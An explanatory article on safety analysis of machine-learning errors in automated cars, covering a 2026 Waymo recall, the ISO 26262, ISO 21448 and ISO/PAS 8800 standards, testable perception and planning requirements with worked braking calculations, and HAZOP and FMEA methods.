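# Safety analysis of AI errors in automotive perception and planning

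## What counts as an AI error, a fault and a functional insufficiency

Automated cars use machine learning to perceive the road and, increasingly, to plan how to drive on it. A perception component turns camera images and other sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, and a planning component turns that description into a path and a speed. Either can produce a wrong output, though most wrong outputs do no damage. Safety analysis involves finding the ones that could hurt someone, tracing them to a cause, estimating the danger and changing the design. It grew out of functional safety, an engineering discipline that deals with broken hardware and mistakes in code. Learned components are hard to fit into that discipline because a neural network can miss a pedestrian even when all the car's hardware and code work as designed. Much of the field's vocabulary distinguishes this kind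 of error from errors caused by broken hardware or coding mistakes.

A collision on 8 May 2026 illustrates these terms. A driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, approached an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line. While it waited, crossing traffic hid the officer from its sensors. The car moved off once the intersection appeared clear and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo reported this to the US vehicle-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), in its papers for recall 26E087, which TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarises. The company started sending corrected software to its cars in mid-September, finished on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times'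 *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) notes that the recall covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole US fleet.

Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces a crash report that Waymo submitted in May, probably about the same event. The public version omits the day, so the match rests on the circumstances: police directing traffic, a full stop, and a start once the cross traffic had cleared. If it is the same collision, it took place in Austin, Texas. The other car had entered the intersection because an officer directed it to, and the Waymo car was already slowing to yield when the two touched. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries. Waymo also recorded that the car was inside its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other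 conditions in which the system is supposed to drive, so driving outside those conditions does not explain the collision.

The cause is less clear than the sequence of events. NHTSA's recall notice describes the defect as a behaviour: after first stopping for an officer's hand signals, the car may not remain stationary. The Chinese news outlet 界面 relayed this description in *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026). TecnoAndroid adds that the system kept no memory of the gesture, and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* says the car "apparently forgot" the order. Both remarks are the writers' own interpretations of the filing and may well be right, but the instruction could have been lost in several parts of the car's software, and none of these accounts identifies which.

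### The driving stack

Engineers usually build an automated car's software as a series of components called the driving stack, in which each component takes the previous one's output as input.

The car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The detector, nearly always a neural network, takes each frame of sensor data and lists the objects in it with their type, position and size. A single frame doesn't show motion, so a tracker links detections of the same object across successive frames and estimates its position and speed. When a truck passes in front of a pedestrian, the detections stop, and a setting in the tracker determines how long the pedestrian stays on the list. If that time is too short, the tracker drops pedestrians who are still there, and if it is too long, the car brakes for pedestrians who have already left. A prediction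 component then estimates where each object will go over the next few seconds, typically as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner selects the car's path and speed, and the control software converts these into steering, braking and acceleration.

Some developers replace most of this with an end-to-end model, a single learned model that maps sensor data to a planned path with few or no checkable intermediate outputs.

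In a conventional stack, the officer collision could have had at least three causes. The tracker may have dropped both the officer and the order to stop after traffic hid the officer for a second or two. The tracker may instead have kept the officer, while the planner treated the order as valid only while the gesture was visible. Or both components may have met their requirements, because nobody had specified how long an officer's signal remains valid. Each cause needs a different repair. For example, lengthening the tracker's memory would not help if the problem lay in the planner.

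### From root cause to harm

Safety engineers describe such events as a chain of cause and effect. The table illustrates the links with an invented case, in which a detector misses a stopped car against low sun, and with what is publicly known about the officer collision.

| Link | Meaning | Stopped car in low sun | Officer collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root cause | The flaw in specification, data, model, training or deployment that explains the next link | Few training images with the sun behind a vehicle | Not public |
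| Functional insufficiency | A weakness that can cause danger although nothing is broken | The detector performs poorly against glare | Not public; three candidates above |
| Triggering condition | The circumstances in a scene that activate the insufficiency | The sun stands directly behind the stopped car | Crossing traffic hides the officer |
| AI error | A discrepancy between what a learned component outputs and the true, specified or acceptable output | No object reported for 20 frames | Not public; perhaps a lost track, perhaps a wrong plan |
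| Hazardous behaviour | Behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm in some situations | The car brakes too late | The car leaves the stop line without the officer's release |
| Harm | Injury to people | Occupants hurt in a collision at 29 km/h | None reported, if the Austin report matches |

The last row follows ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, which counts only physical injury or damage to people's health as harm. By that definition, a collision that causes only property damage stops one step short of harm. An analyst should still treat it as seriously as one that injures someone, because in Austin only a low speed and perhaps some luck prevented an injury.

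A calculation for the low-sun case shows why engineers distinguish the error from the hazardous behaviour. Suppose the automated car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the stopped car comes into view 80 m ahead. The detector processes ten frames a second, so the automated car travels 2 m per frame. The tracker confirms an object after three detections in a row. The planner and brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. The car then slows at 6 m/s² and stops after a further 20² / (2 × 6) ≈ 33 m.

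If the detector misses the stopped car for the first 15 frames, the tracker confirms it at 44 m, braking starts at 38 m, and the approaching car stops with about 5 m to spare. If the detector misses it for 20 frames, braking starts at 28 m and the approaching car hits the stopped car at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 28) = 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. Rating errors only by the number of missed frames would treat the two cases as nearly the same, even though the extra half second of missed frames causes a collision.

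A fault is an abnormal condition in hardware or software, such as a flipped memory bit or a coding mistake, that can cause an error. If a bit flips in the memory that holds the network's weights, the detector may miss the same car in the same 20 frames even when the sun is not near the car. The term "AI error" covers the miss in both cases because it describes the output, whatever the cause. Lawyers and insurers also use "fault" to mean blame, and the word has that meaning in the warning on Platform Aeronaut's page that involvement in a crash does not establish fault.

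A functional insufficiency lies either in the specification or in the performance. Suppose the specification requires a detector to detect stopped cars from 40 m onwards. Even if the detector meets this requirement perfectly, a car travelling at 20 m/s cannot stop in that distance, so the specification is insufficient. If the requirement is 60 m and the detector manages only 40 m in low sun, the specification is adequate but the performance is insufficient. This distinction determines who has to act, because more training data will not help a team whose detector already meets the requirement.

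Faults and performance insufficiencies can be hard to tell apart in practice. If a programmer swaps the red and blue colour channels somewhere between training and deployment, the coding mistake is a fault, but from outside it looks just like a badly trained network, with somewhat worse detection everywhere and a collapse on a few kinds of object. Mislabelled training images, by contrast, count as the root cause of a functional insufficiency, because the network computes what its training produced and nothing abnormal happens when the car drives. Teams that blame every poor detection on a lack of training data will eventually retrain a network to compensate for a bug.

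### Why perception and planning need different yardsticks

The definition of an AI error allows for a "true, specified or acceptable" output because no single yardstick works along the whole stack.

A detector's output can be compared with facts outside the car, such as where a pedestrian stood. Engineers call the best available record of these facts the ground truth. They obtain it from people who label recorded images, from more accurate reference sensors or, in simulation, from the simulator's own list of objects. If a pedestrian stood 20 m ahead and the detector reports 21.4 m, the error is 1.4 m, and two engineers who share the recording will agree on it. The ground truth can itself be wrong or incomplete, because labellers make mistakes and cannot mark a person whom no sensor captured. Some outputs also need interpretation. Whether a raised hand means "stop" or "wait, then go" depends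 as much on convention as on the hand's position. Even so, a right answer normally exists, and better labelling brings the record closer to it.

A plan has no such counterpart. A car behind a van that blocks the lane may wait, or may pass when the other lane is free, and both can be good driving. A plan's distance from the path a human driver took in the same place is a poor measure of danger, although plentiful recordings of human driving make it tempting to use. If the recorded driver stops 4 m behind a queue, a planner that stops 7 m behind it differs by 3 m and endangers nobody. If the driver passes a cyclist with 1.3 m of clearance, a planner whose path runs 0.4 m closer leaves only 0.9 m. The second plan would break a requirement to leave at least 1 m, though it deviates less than a seventh as far as the first.

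Recordings also don't show how other road users would have reacted if the car had behaved differently, for example how the driver behind would have responded to earlier braking. Engineers therefore distinguish open-loop testing, which compares outputs with recorded data, from closed-loop testing, in which the outputs drive a real or simulated vehicle and the surroundings respond. They can evaluate a detector largely with open-loop tests, but they need closed-loop tests for a planner. Even then, someone must first define which results are acceptable, such as a minimum clearance or a rule that the car stays put until the officer releases it. Reasonable people can disagree about such limits, and therefore about whether a planning error has occurred.

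Errors in probabilistic predictions generally have to be judged over many forecasts. If a prediction component gives a cyclist a 10 per cent chance of turning left and the cyclist turns left, that one case doesn't prove the forecast was wrong. In 1,000 such forecasts, about 100 of the cyclists should turn left. If 300 do, the component's probability is too low.

Whether a component made an error also depends on the information it received. If Waymo's tracker had dropped the officer, the planner received an intersection without an officer, and moving off may have been an acceptable response. The error would then lie upstream of the planner. If the input still contained the officer and the order, moving off was a planning error. Waymo's other filings from 2026 contain both kinds of error. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that detected a possibly impassable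 flooded lane and slowed without stopping, while NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives wrong priorities among hazards, failure to recognise a construction zone, or both as the cause. An end-to-end model has no intermediate list of objects to check for the officer, so it is often impossible to tell which kind of error occurred.

### The three standards

Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) together cover AI errors, faults and functional insufficiencies. US law does not require manufacturers to follow any of them. On NHTSA's recall form, manufacturers describe a "defect", which can mean a fault, an insufficiency or the resulting behaviour, so anyone using recall filings has to work out which one is meant.

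ISO 26262 (current edition 2018) covers faults. It separates random hardware failures, such as a flipped memory bit, from systematic ones, such as a coding mistake that takes effect whenever the same conditions recur. ISO 21448 (2022), the standard for "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers functional insufficiencies and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The low-sun case falls under ISO 21448 and the flipped bit under ISO 26262. The officer collision probably falls under ISO 21448 too, unless a coding mistake caused it, which would put it under ISO 26262.

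The third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), deals specifically with AI elements and overlaps with the other two. Its stated scope is dangerous vehicle behaviour that stems from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements". ISO 21448 covers the first of these causes, and ISO 26262 covers the other two. ISO/PAS 8800 concentrates on machine learning, but ISO states that it does not go into the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. An engineer analysing a particular detector will find a framework there but will need other sources for much of the technique.

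Two of its clauses matter most for error analysis. According to ISO's public contents list, clause 6.7 covers error concepts, fault models and causal models in three parts: the cause-and-effect chain, classes of root cause, and a classification of errors by their safety impact. Clause 13, on the safety analysis of AI systems, takes up about six pages and mainly covers the scope of the analysis, analysis based on test results, and analysis techniques. It follows the clause on testing, which matches the usual order of work, since test results feed the analysis. The safety analysis of datasets is in clause 11.4.3, which is roughly as long as the whole of clause 13, so a team that reads only clause 13 will miss it.

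ISO/PAS 8800 is provisional. ISO uses a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which has a limited life, to publish a document before it has the wider agreement that a full International Standard requires. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved the document to stage 90.92, its code for a text that is due for revision. The December 2024 edition remains the reference until a successor appears. The successor may change clause numbers and definitions, so a safety argument that cites ISO/PAS 8800 should give the edition.

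The analysis runs in this order, with returns to earlier steps whenever a later one turns up something new:

1. Write safety requirements that an output can pass or fail.
2. List the errors that could violate them, working forward from each component and back from dangerous manoeuvres.
3. Search for errors that actually occur, using recorded data, simulated traffic and deliberately injected faults.
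4. Rank the errors by their effect on driving.
5. Trace the important ones to a root cause.
6. Estimate how often they lead to harm.
7. Change the design and check that the change worked.

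## Writing a safety requirement that an error can be checked against

An AI error matters to a safety analysis when it breaks a safety requirement, so engineers have to turn a vehicle-level hazard into a testable requirement for one component. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) uses automatic braking for pedestrians as its example. It distinguishes what the vehicle must achieve (no collisions with pedestrians), what engineers assume about the driving environment, and what the perception and control components do. If an assumption is false, the car can hit a pedestrian even when the detector meets its requirement.

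### From missed stop signs to a detection rate

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, gives a complete example for a neural network that finds traffic signs in video frames. The danger is that the car drives past a stop sign without stopping.

The vehicle-level analysis first sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Hawkins leaves the number open. If the limit is one and the car meets 200 stop signs in that distance, the chance of missing any single sign may be at most 1 in 200, or 0.5 per cent.

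The network doesn't get just one look at each sign, however. The camera records the sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the system architect decides how many detections the car needs per sign, and the car's speed and brakes determine how early it needs them. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The network detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which a sign stands within 80 m.
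- Where there is no stop sign, the network "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
- The system places each stop sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

The limit on false detections exists because a car that stops for no reason can cause a rear-end collision or a sudden overtaking manoeuvre. The position limit prevents the car from obeying a sign meant for another road. If a sign for traffic leaving a motorway appears to stand on the main carriageway, the car may brake abruptly among fast vehicles.

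### Defining the input space

A requirement also needs a stated range of inputs to which it applies. Hawkins defines this range twice, once for the world and once for the data.

The semantic input space describes the world in which the car drives, building on the operational design domain. For the stop-sign detector, it includes four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden (none, 10 or 50 per cent). This gives 1,728 combinations. Hawkins wants data for every viable one, but the example dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 sign types, an average of less than one image for each sign type in each combination. Synthetic rain, fog and glare have to supply some of the missing conditions.

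The syntactic input space describes properties of the data that reach the network, such as image size and resolution. If the definition fixes the order of the colour channels, swapping red and blue would violate it, even on a clear day with a clean sign. Software in front of the network can check some of these properties. In Hawkins's design, it may reject frames that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, which can put the car into a safe state.

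The boundary of the input space also determines who has to deal with an error. If a stop sign falls outside that space because a branch hides 70 per cent of it, the detector breaks no requirement by missing it, but the car still drives through the junction. The vehicle team then needs another safeguard, such as a map that contains the sign. It also needs one when testing shows that the detector works in a narrower range of conditions than intended. Hawkins's chosen model reached its target score only up to a haze level of 0.5 on the scale used in the test, and ISO/PAS 8800 requires the detector team to report such a limit to the vehicle team.

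### Checking the 80 metres

Hawkins explains that the detection distance depends on the car's top speed and its worst-case braking, but gives no values for them. A reader can check what the 80 m allows. Suppose 0.5 seconds pass between the first detection and the start of braking, and the car then slows at a comfortable 3 m/s². At speed v it needs

0.5v + v² / (2 × 3) metres.

Setting this equal to 80 gives v ≈ 20.5 m/s, or 74 km/h. Below that speed the requirement is sufficient.

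Hawkins's car drives on British roads, where the limit on an open single carriageway is 60 mph (26.8 m/s). At that speed the car needs 133 m to stop when braking at 3 m/s². If it first detects the sign at 80 m and brakes at that rate, it passes the sign at 64 km/h. It could still stop by braking hard, at 5.4 m/s², but a wet road may not allow that. If the team has to assume only 2 m/s² for standing water and worn tyres, 80 m is enough up to 61 km/h, and a car travelling at 74 km/h needs 115 m. The specification is then insufficient, so the team has to require a longer detection range or slow the car in the rain.

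For objects that move, the necessary range depends on what the planner might do. Milojevic, Zardini and colleagues (2025) derive it in *CODEI* by simulating the car's journeys and recording every future position that the planner checks for collisions. For each position, they trace other road users' possible movements backwards to find where a vehicle could be now and still arrive there at the same moment as the car. The perception system must detect objects in all of those places, with miss and false-detection rates below a set threshold. Different planners check different positions, so a new planner can invalidate the detector's requirements even if the detector hasn't changed.

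### How a requirement goes wrong

Some requirements are untestable because their wording has more than one meaning, as with Hawkins's limit on false detections. It could mean that the network must not report a non-existent sign with more than 99 per cent confidence, but then a detector that reported non-existent signs at 98 per cent confidence in every frame would pass. More probably, Hawkins means that over 99 per cent of frames must be free of false detections. At ten frames a second, that still permits up to 360 frames with false detections an hour. These may be harmless if they are scattered, but several in a row could make the car brake.

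Other requirements contain no criterion at all. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) documents an open-source pedestrian-braking system that runs only in simulation. One of its requirements is that the detector "perform as required in all situations" within its operational design domain, which nobody can test without the numbers in the other requirements. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers, mostly from the Swedish car industry. They found that teams add abilities such as trajectory prediction without specifying the expected accuracy or reaction time, and that timing requirements go out of date when the computing hardware changes.

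A requirement can also state a clear number and still leave out time. A car that approaches a sign at 20 m/s and records ten frames a second captures about 40 frames over the last 80 m. If the tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector that detects 19 of every 20 signs in all their frames and the other in none scores exactly 95 per cent. Over 200 signs it misses ten, which is ten times the supposed allowance. Missed frames tend to cluster in this way because the same glare or branch affects consecutive frames.

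SMIRK has a better requirement, which allows the detector to miss a pedestrian within 80 m in at most one of five consecutive frames, in 99 per cent of such sequences. A detector could still meet this requirement while missing one pedestrian in 100 completely, if the bad sequences all came from that pedestrian. Counting whole encounters is safer. For the stop sign, a team could write: "On approaches at up to 18 m/s, the detector shall report the sign in three consecutive frames before the car is 63 m away, for at least 199 of every 200 signs." Under the earlier assumptions, 63 m is the stopping distance at 18 m/s. At that speed, the detector has about nine frames between 80 m and 63 m in which to report the sign three times in a row.

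A tempting mistake is to replace several requirements with an average score. Hawkins combines all three stop-sign requirements into a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how many signs the detector finds, how many of its reports are correct and how well its boxes fit the signs in the image. It is convenient for comparing models, but fewer false detections can offset missed signs, and the score doesn't account for distance in metres or the order of the frames.

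Hawkins asks the team to justify the threshold by showing that any box that fails it also breaks the 1.2 m limit. For safety, the team needs to show the converse, that any box with a position error above 1.2 m fails the threshold. That can easily be false. Suppose a sign 0.75 m wide stands 75 m from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. The sign is then 10 pixels wide in the image. A box of 9 by 9 pixels inside the true box of 10 by 10 overlaps it by 81 per cent, well above the 50 per cent that testers commonly accept as a match. But if the software calculates distance from the width of the box, it places the sign at 83 m, an error of 8 m.

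### Requirements on a planner

For a planner, the requirement itself has to define which plans are acceptable, and one way to do this is with rules. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a well-known set called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can guarantee to avoid every collision, because a car with others on all sides cannot stop them from driving into it. RSS therefore requires the car not to cause a collision, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do.

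For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum distance is

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B),

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate B while the rear car accelerates at a during its response time and then brakes only at b. With both cars at 20 m/s, ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 40 m. If the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it falls to 22 m. The rule is precise, but its strictness depends on parameters that the proposal leaves to discussion with regulators.

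An RSS rule also includes a response for when the condition no longer holds, for example because another car has cut in. An analyst can therefore check a recording for both the distance and the response. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) notes that the prescribed responses can be harsh on passengers, and that the safety proof applies only under the assumptions of each scenario.

IEEE 2846, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the minimum assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, without imposing a formula such as the one above. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) gives the example of pedestrians, who could jump sideways into the road at any moment. A car that always expected this could hardly drive past a pavement, so the developer has to decide what is reasonably foreseeable. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) expressed such assumptions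 as limits on movement and took the values from driving data. According to the working group's page, IEEE's *WG*, the standard does not cover perception or prediction errors. A planner can therefore satisfy every assumption and still cause a collision because the detector placed the car in front 10 m too far away.

Limits on acceleration or clearance are simpler to write and measure, but they must allow for errors elsewhere in the stack. Suppose the car must leave a cyclist at least 1 m of clearance. If the detector may misplace the cyclist by up to 0.5 m and the steering may deviate from the planned path by up to 0.1 m, the planner has to aim for 1.6 m. Limits can also conflict. Capping braking at 3 m/s² keeps passengers comfortable, but the car may need to brake harder if a child runs into the road, so the requirement has to specify when avoiding a collision takes priority over comfort.

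Developers can instead set an outcome rate, such as a maximum number of fatal collisions per hour. This comes closest to what the public cares about. The UN's first global regulation for fully automated driving dates to 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). It makes a broadly similar comparison, requiring the system to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (WAM, *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But an outcome rate cannot show whether a particular plan was wrong, and testing it is very slow. The original RSS paper puts the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. Showing a rate a thousand times lower would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. A developer therefore needs an outcome rate for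 the vehicle, rules or limits for the planner, and an argument connecting the two.

### Breaking down the risk of the whole vehicle

Whether the existing standards supply that argument is disputed. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. The paper objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the vehicle's acceptable risk into targets for the AI component. ISO/PAS 8800 relies on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for these targets, but the paper argues that neither provides them for Level 3 and above.

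ISO 26262 calls for engineers to resolve every error they identify. If the requirement is to locate pedestrians within 50 m to an accuracy of 1 m, thorough testing of any current perception system will always find violations. ISO 21448 recommends deriving component performance from a vehicle-level risk target, but is vague about how to do so.

At Level 2, where the driver supervises constantly, the gap matters less. A simple limit on steering force can prevent the errors that a driver could not correct, and the driver handles the rest. Perception components in such cars are often rated QM ("quality management"), which means ISO 26262 requires no special safety measures for them. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) warns that these components can still cause hazards through functional insufficiencies, so a QM rating does not justify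 leaving out the requirement.

The remedy that Werling and colleagues propose is to give each hazardous scenario a share of the total acceptable risk. Their figures are illustrative. In one scenario, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane, and the automated car must not hit it. This happens once in 50 hours of driving. Without a reaction a collision is certain, and one collision in ten is fatal. If the scenario may contribute at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the permitted probability of failing to react is

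10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷,

or one failure in two million encounters. No test programme can stage that many, so the design uses radar, camera and lidar separately and brakes when two of the three detect the obstacle. If the sensors failed independently, each could miss about one obstacle in 2,450.

The sensors don't fail independently, though. Radar and lidar both have difficulty with stationary objects, such as the obstacle here. Werling and colleagues therefore measure how far away each sensor detects the obstacle and feed the distributions, with their dependencies, into a simulation. They don't use a pass/fail distance because a late detection can still reduce the speed of impact, and counting it as a total failure would exaggerate the risk. In their example, the first simulation gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the human rate for all scenarios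 together. They solve this by limiting how much faster the car may drive than the traffic in the next lane, without needing a better detector. In this method, component requirements come partly from the simulation, and the team revises them until the total risk is acceptable.

The objection is correct about what ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out, and Hawkins's example supports it, because the example lacks both the permitted number of missed signs and the calculation that leads to 95 per cent. The objection is less convincing as a reason to do without the standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to trace the AI element's requirements to the vehicle's and to report where the element falls short, and a risk breakdown needs this information. Werling and colleagues themselves use the standard to develop their neural networks, and keep ISO 26262 for hardware faults and coding mistakes.

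The researchers' own method also depends on extensive fleet data and a list of hazardous scenarios, and they acknowledge that no known technique can prove such a list complete. A motorway traffic jam is about the easiest setting to draw up a list for. A robotaxi developer would have to include police officers directing traffic and estimate how often crossing vehicles block them from view.

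## Listing possible errors with guide words, failure modes and control loops

Once engineers have testable requirements, they list the errors that could violate them. They do this before testing, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to include. ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the standard's aim as reducing the risk from hazardous scenarios, both known and unknown. Listing errors makes some of the unknown hazardous scenarios known.

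Engineers commonly use three methods to list possible errors. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they consider how each output could deviate from what the designers intended. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they consider how each part could fail. In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they consider when each command to the vehicle would be dangerous.

One invented example can illustrate all three methods. A car drives through a town at 14 m/s (50 km/h), and a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 m ahead. The frame rate, tracker, response time and braking are the same as in the low-sun example. The car travels about 8 m before it starts to brake and 16 m while braking, so the detector must start reporting the pedestrian at least 25 m away. Because the car covers 1.4 m per frame, the detector can miss the pedestrian in the first ten frames without causing a collision.

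### Guide words

The chemical industry developed HAZOP in the 1970s to analyse flows through pipes. Engineers took each flow and asked what would happen if there were more of it, less of it, none, or a flow in the wrong direction. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, adapted these guide words to learned perception. They apply them at the point where perception hands its description of the road to the planner, because the planner has nothing else to check that description against. The analysis goes as follows:

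1. Describe a driving scenario, including the road, the weather, the car's goal and what would count as failure.
2. Choose one piece of information that the planner receives, such as the pedestrian's position.
3. Combine it with a guide word and write down what the combination would mean.
4. Decide whether this deviation is hazardous in the scenario, and what could follow.
5. List credible causes, and write a requirement that prevents the deviation or limits its effects.

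The next table applies eight of Molloy and McDermid's ten guide words to the pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that the other two, "more" and "part of", largely overlap with these eight.

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The detector never reports the pedestrian | The car does not brake |
| Less | It reports one of three people crossing together | The planner steers around one and towards the others |
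| As well as | It reports a pedestrian where there is only a shadow | The car brakes hard and the vehicle behind hits it |
| Other than | It reports a signpost instead of a pedestrian | The planner expects the object to stay where it is |
| Reverse | It reports that the pedestrian is walking back to the kerb | The planner expects a clear lane |
| Early | It reports a pedestrian 90 m away | The car brakes for someone who will have crossed long before |
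| Late | It first reports the pedestrian at 20 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 27 km/h |
| Intermittent | It reports the pedestrian in every other frame | The tracker never gets three detections in a row, so the car does not brake |

Molloy and McDermid added "intermittent" to the classical guide words because of known malfunctions, including the March 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed the road. The software kept changing its classification of Herzberg, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement. At one point it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road. Molloy and McDermid also count the case as "late" because the car identified the danger only 1.2 seconds before impact.

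Many deviations are harmless in one scenario and dangerous in another. Molloy and McDermid show a Tesla that mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. Slowing down for it on an empty road hurts nobody, but a driver close behind would not expect it and could hit the car. Other deviations are physically impossible, such as a negative distance to an object in front of a forward-looking radar. These are still worth recording because they lead to an easy-to-meet requirement that the software detect and reject impossible values.

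The main practical problem is the number of combinations. If the detector passes on four pieces of information, ten guide words and 20 scenarios produce 800 combinations to assess. At ten minutes each, a team of five would need about 670 person-hours for one component. Analysts can reduce this by skipping guide words that repeat an earlier result, but they have to judge which ones to skip. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt guide words to a new field, and that success depends heavily on the analysts and how they work together. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which adapts guide words to a medical robot, also concludes that the results depend on the analysts' creativity.

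### A checklist for cameras

One way to reduce this dependence is to do the work once and publish it. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP* in 2015. They modelled how information travels from a light source through the air to an object, then to the camera and into the vision software. They divided this path into seven locations, described them with 52 parameters, and combined each parameter with 17 guide words. At least three of them analysed each location independently before the group compared results. The 884 combinations produced 947 meaningful entries, since one combination can have several meanings. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in *test data for dependable computer vision applications* that the work took nine experts a year and that the list has since grown to over 1,000 entries.

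The checklist's entries mostly describe triggering conditions, such as a lamp that flickers at 50 Hz, one object that completely hides another, or a camera iris that opens too early. Molloy and McDermid's guide words describe errors in the output. An analyst needs both, and can use the checklist to fill in the "causes" column of a HAZOP table. For the pedestrian, the analyst could use it to identify flickering street lighting as a possible cause of "intermittent" detections, which few people would think of when discussing planners.

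Zendel and colleagues also checked whether the listed conditions are difficult. They marked these conditions in two public datasets for stereo matching, which estimates distance from two camera images, and found that six algorithms performed worse where the conditions occurred. A follow-up, *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (Zendel, 2017), used nine algorithms and five datasets and found that frames containing listed hazards tended to be the difficult ones. These results support the entries on the list but cannot show how many hazards are missing from it. Stereo matching also differs from recognising pedestrians, so a team should repeat the check with its own detector.

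### Failure modes

FMEA starts from the parts of a system. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) describes five steps. The analyst divides the system into components, states what each one does, and lists how it could fail, with the cause and effect of each failure. The analyst then rates each failure mode and chooses countermeasures for the worst. The rating is usually the product of three scores, for the severity of the effect, the probability of the failure and the difficulty of detecting it in time. If each score runs from 1 to 5, the rating lies between 1 and 125.

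For a learned component, the "parts" can include the stages of development as well as the hardware and software in the car. This invented extract covers the pedestrian example:

| Part or stage | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Severity × probability × difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | Labellers skip half-hidden pedestrians | Unclear instructions | The detector reports such pedestrians late | 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 |
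| Detector | Reports a pedestrian who is not there | Shadows that look like people | Hard braking, collision from behind | 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 |
| Detector | Misses a pedestrian | Too few night images | The car does not brake | 5 × 2 × 4 = 40 |
| Computer | Outputs arrive 0.5 s late | Overload | Braking starts 7 m later | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |

In this table, the phantom pedestrian ranks above the missed one. Raising the missed pedestrian's probability score from 2 to 3 would reverse the order, and two competent engineers could easily differ by one point.

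A rating scale can even run in the wrong direction. As printed, the detection scale of Sulaman and colleagues gives 5 to failures that existing controls will very probably detect. Multiplying by this score moves these failures up the list, when the rating is meant to move them down.

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, replaced part of this judgement with measurements. They listed eight failure modes of a sign-recognition system in their FMEA, including late output, a blocked camera and a cyberattack, and concentrated on one, mistaking one sign for another. They assigned each pair of signs a severity level of 0, 1 or 2, scored as 0, 1 or 10 points, and based the probability on how often a network confused the signs in test images. They left out the detection score because the system works in real time.

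The resulting risk scores determined how much weight each of three networks received in a joint decision. On about 6,300 test images, the weighted combination made 11 severe errors, compared with 17 for the best single network. Weighting by danger seems to help, although the difference is only six images.

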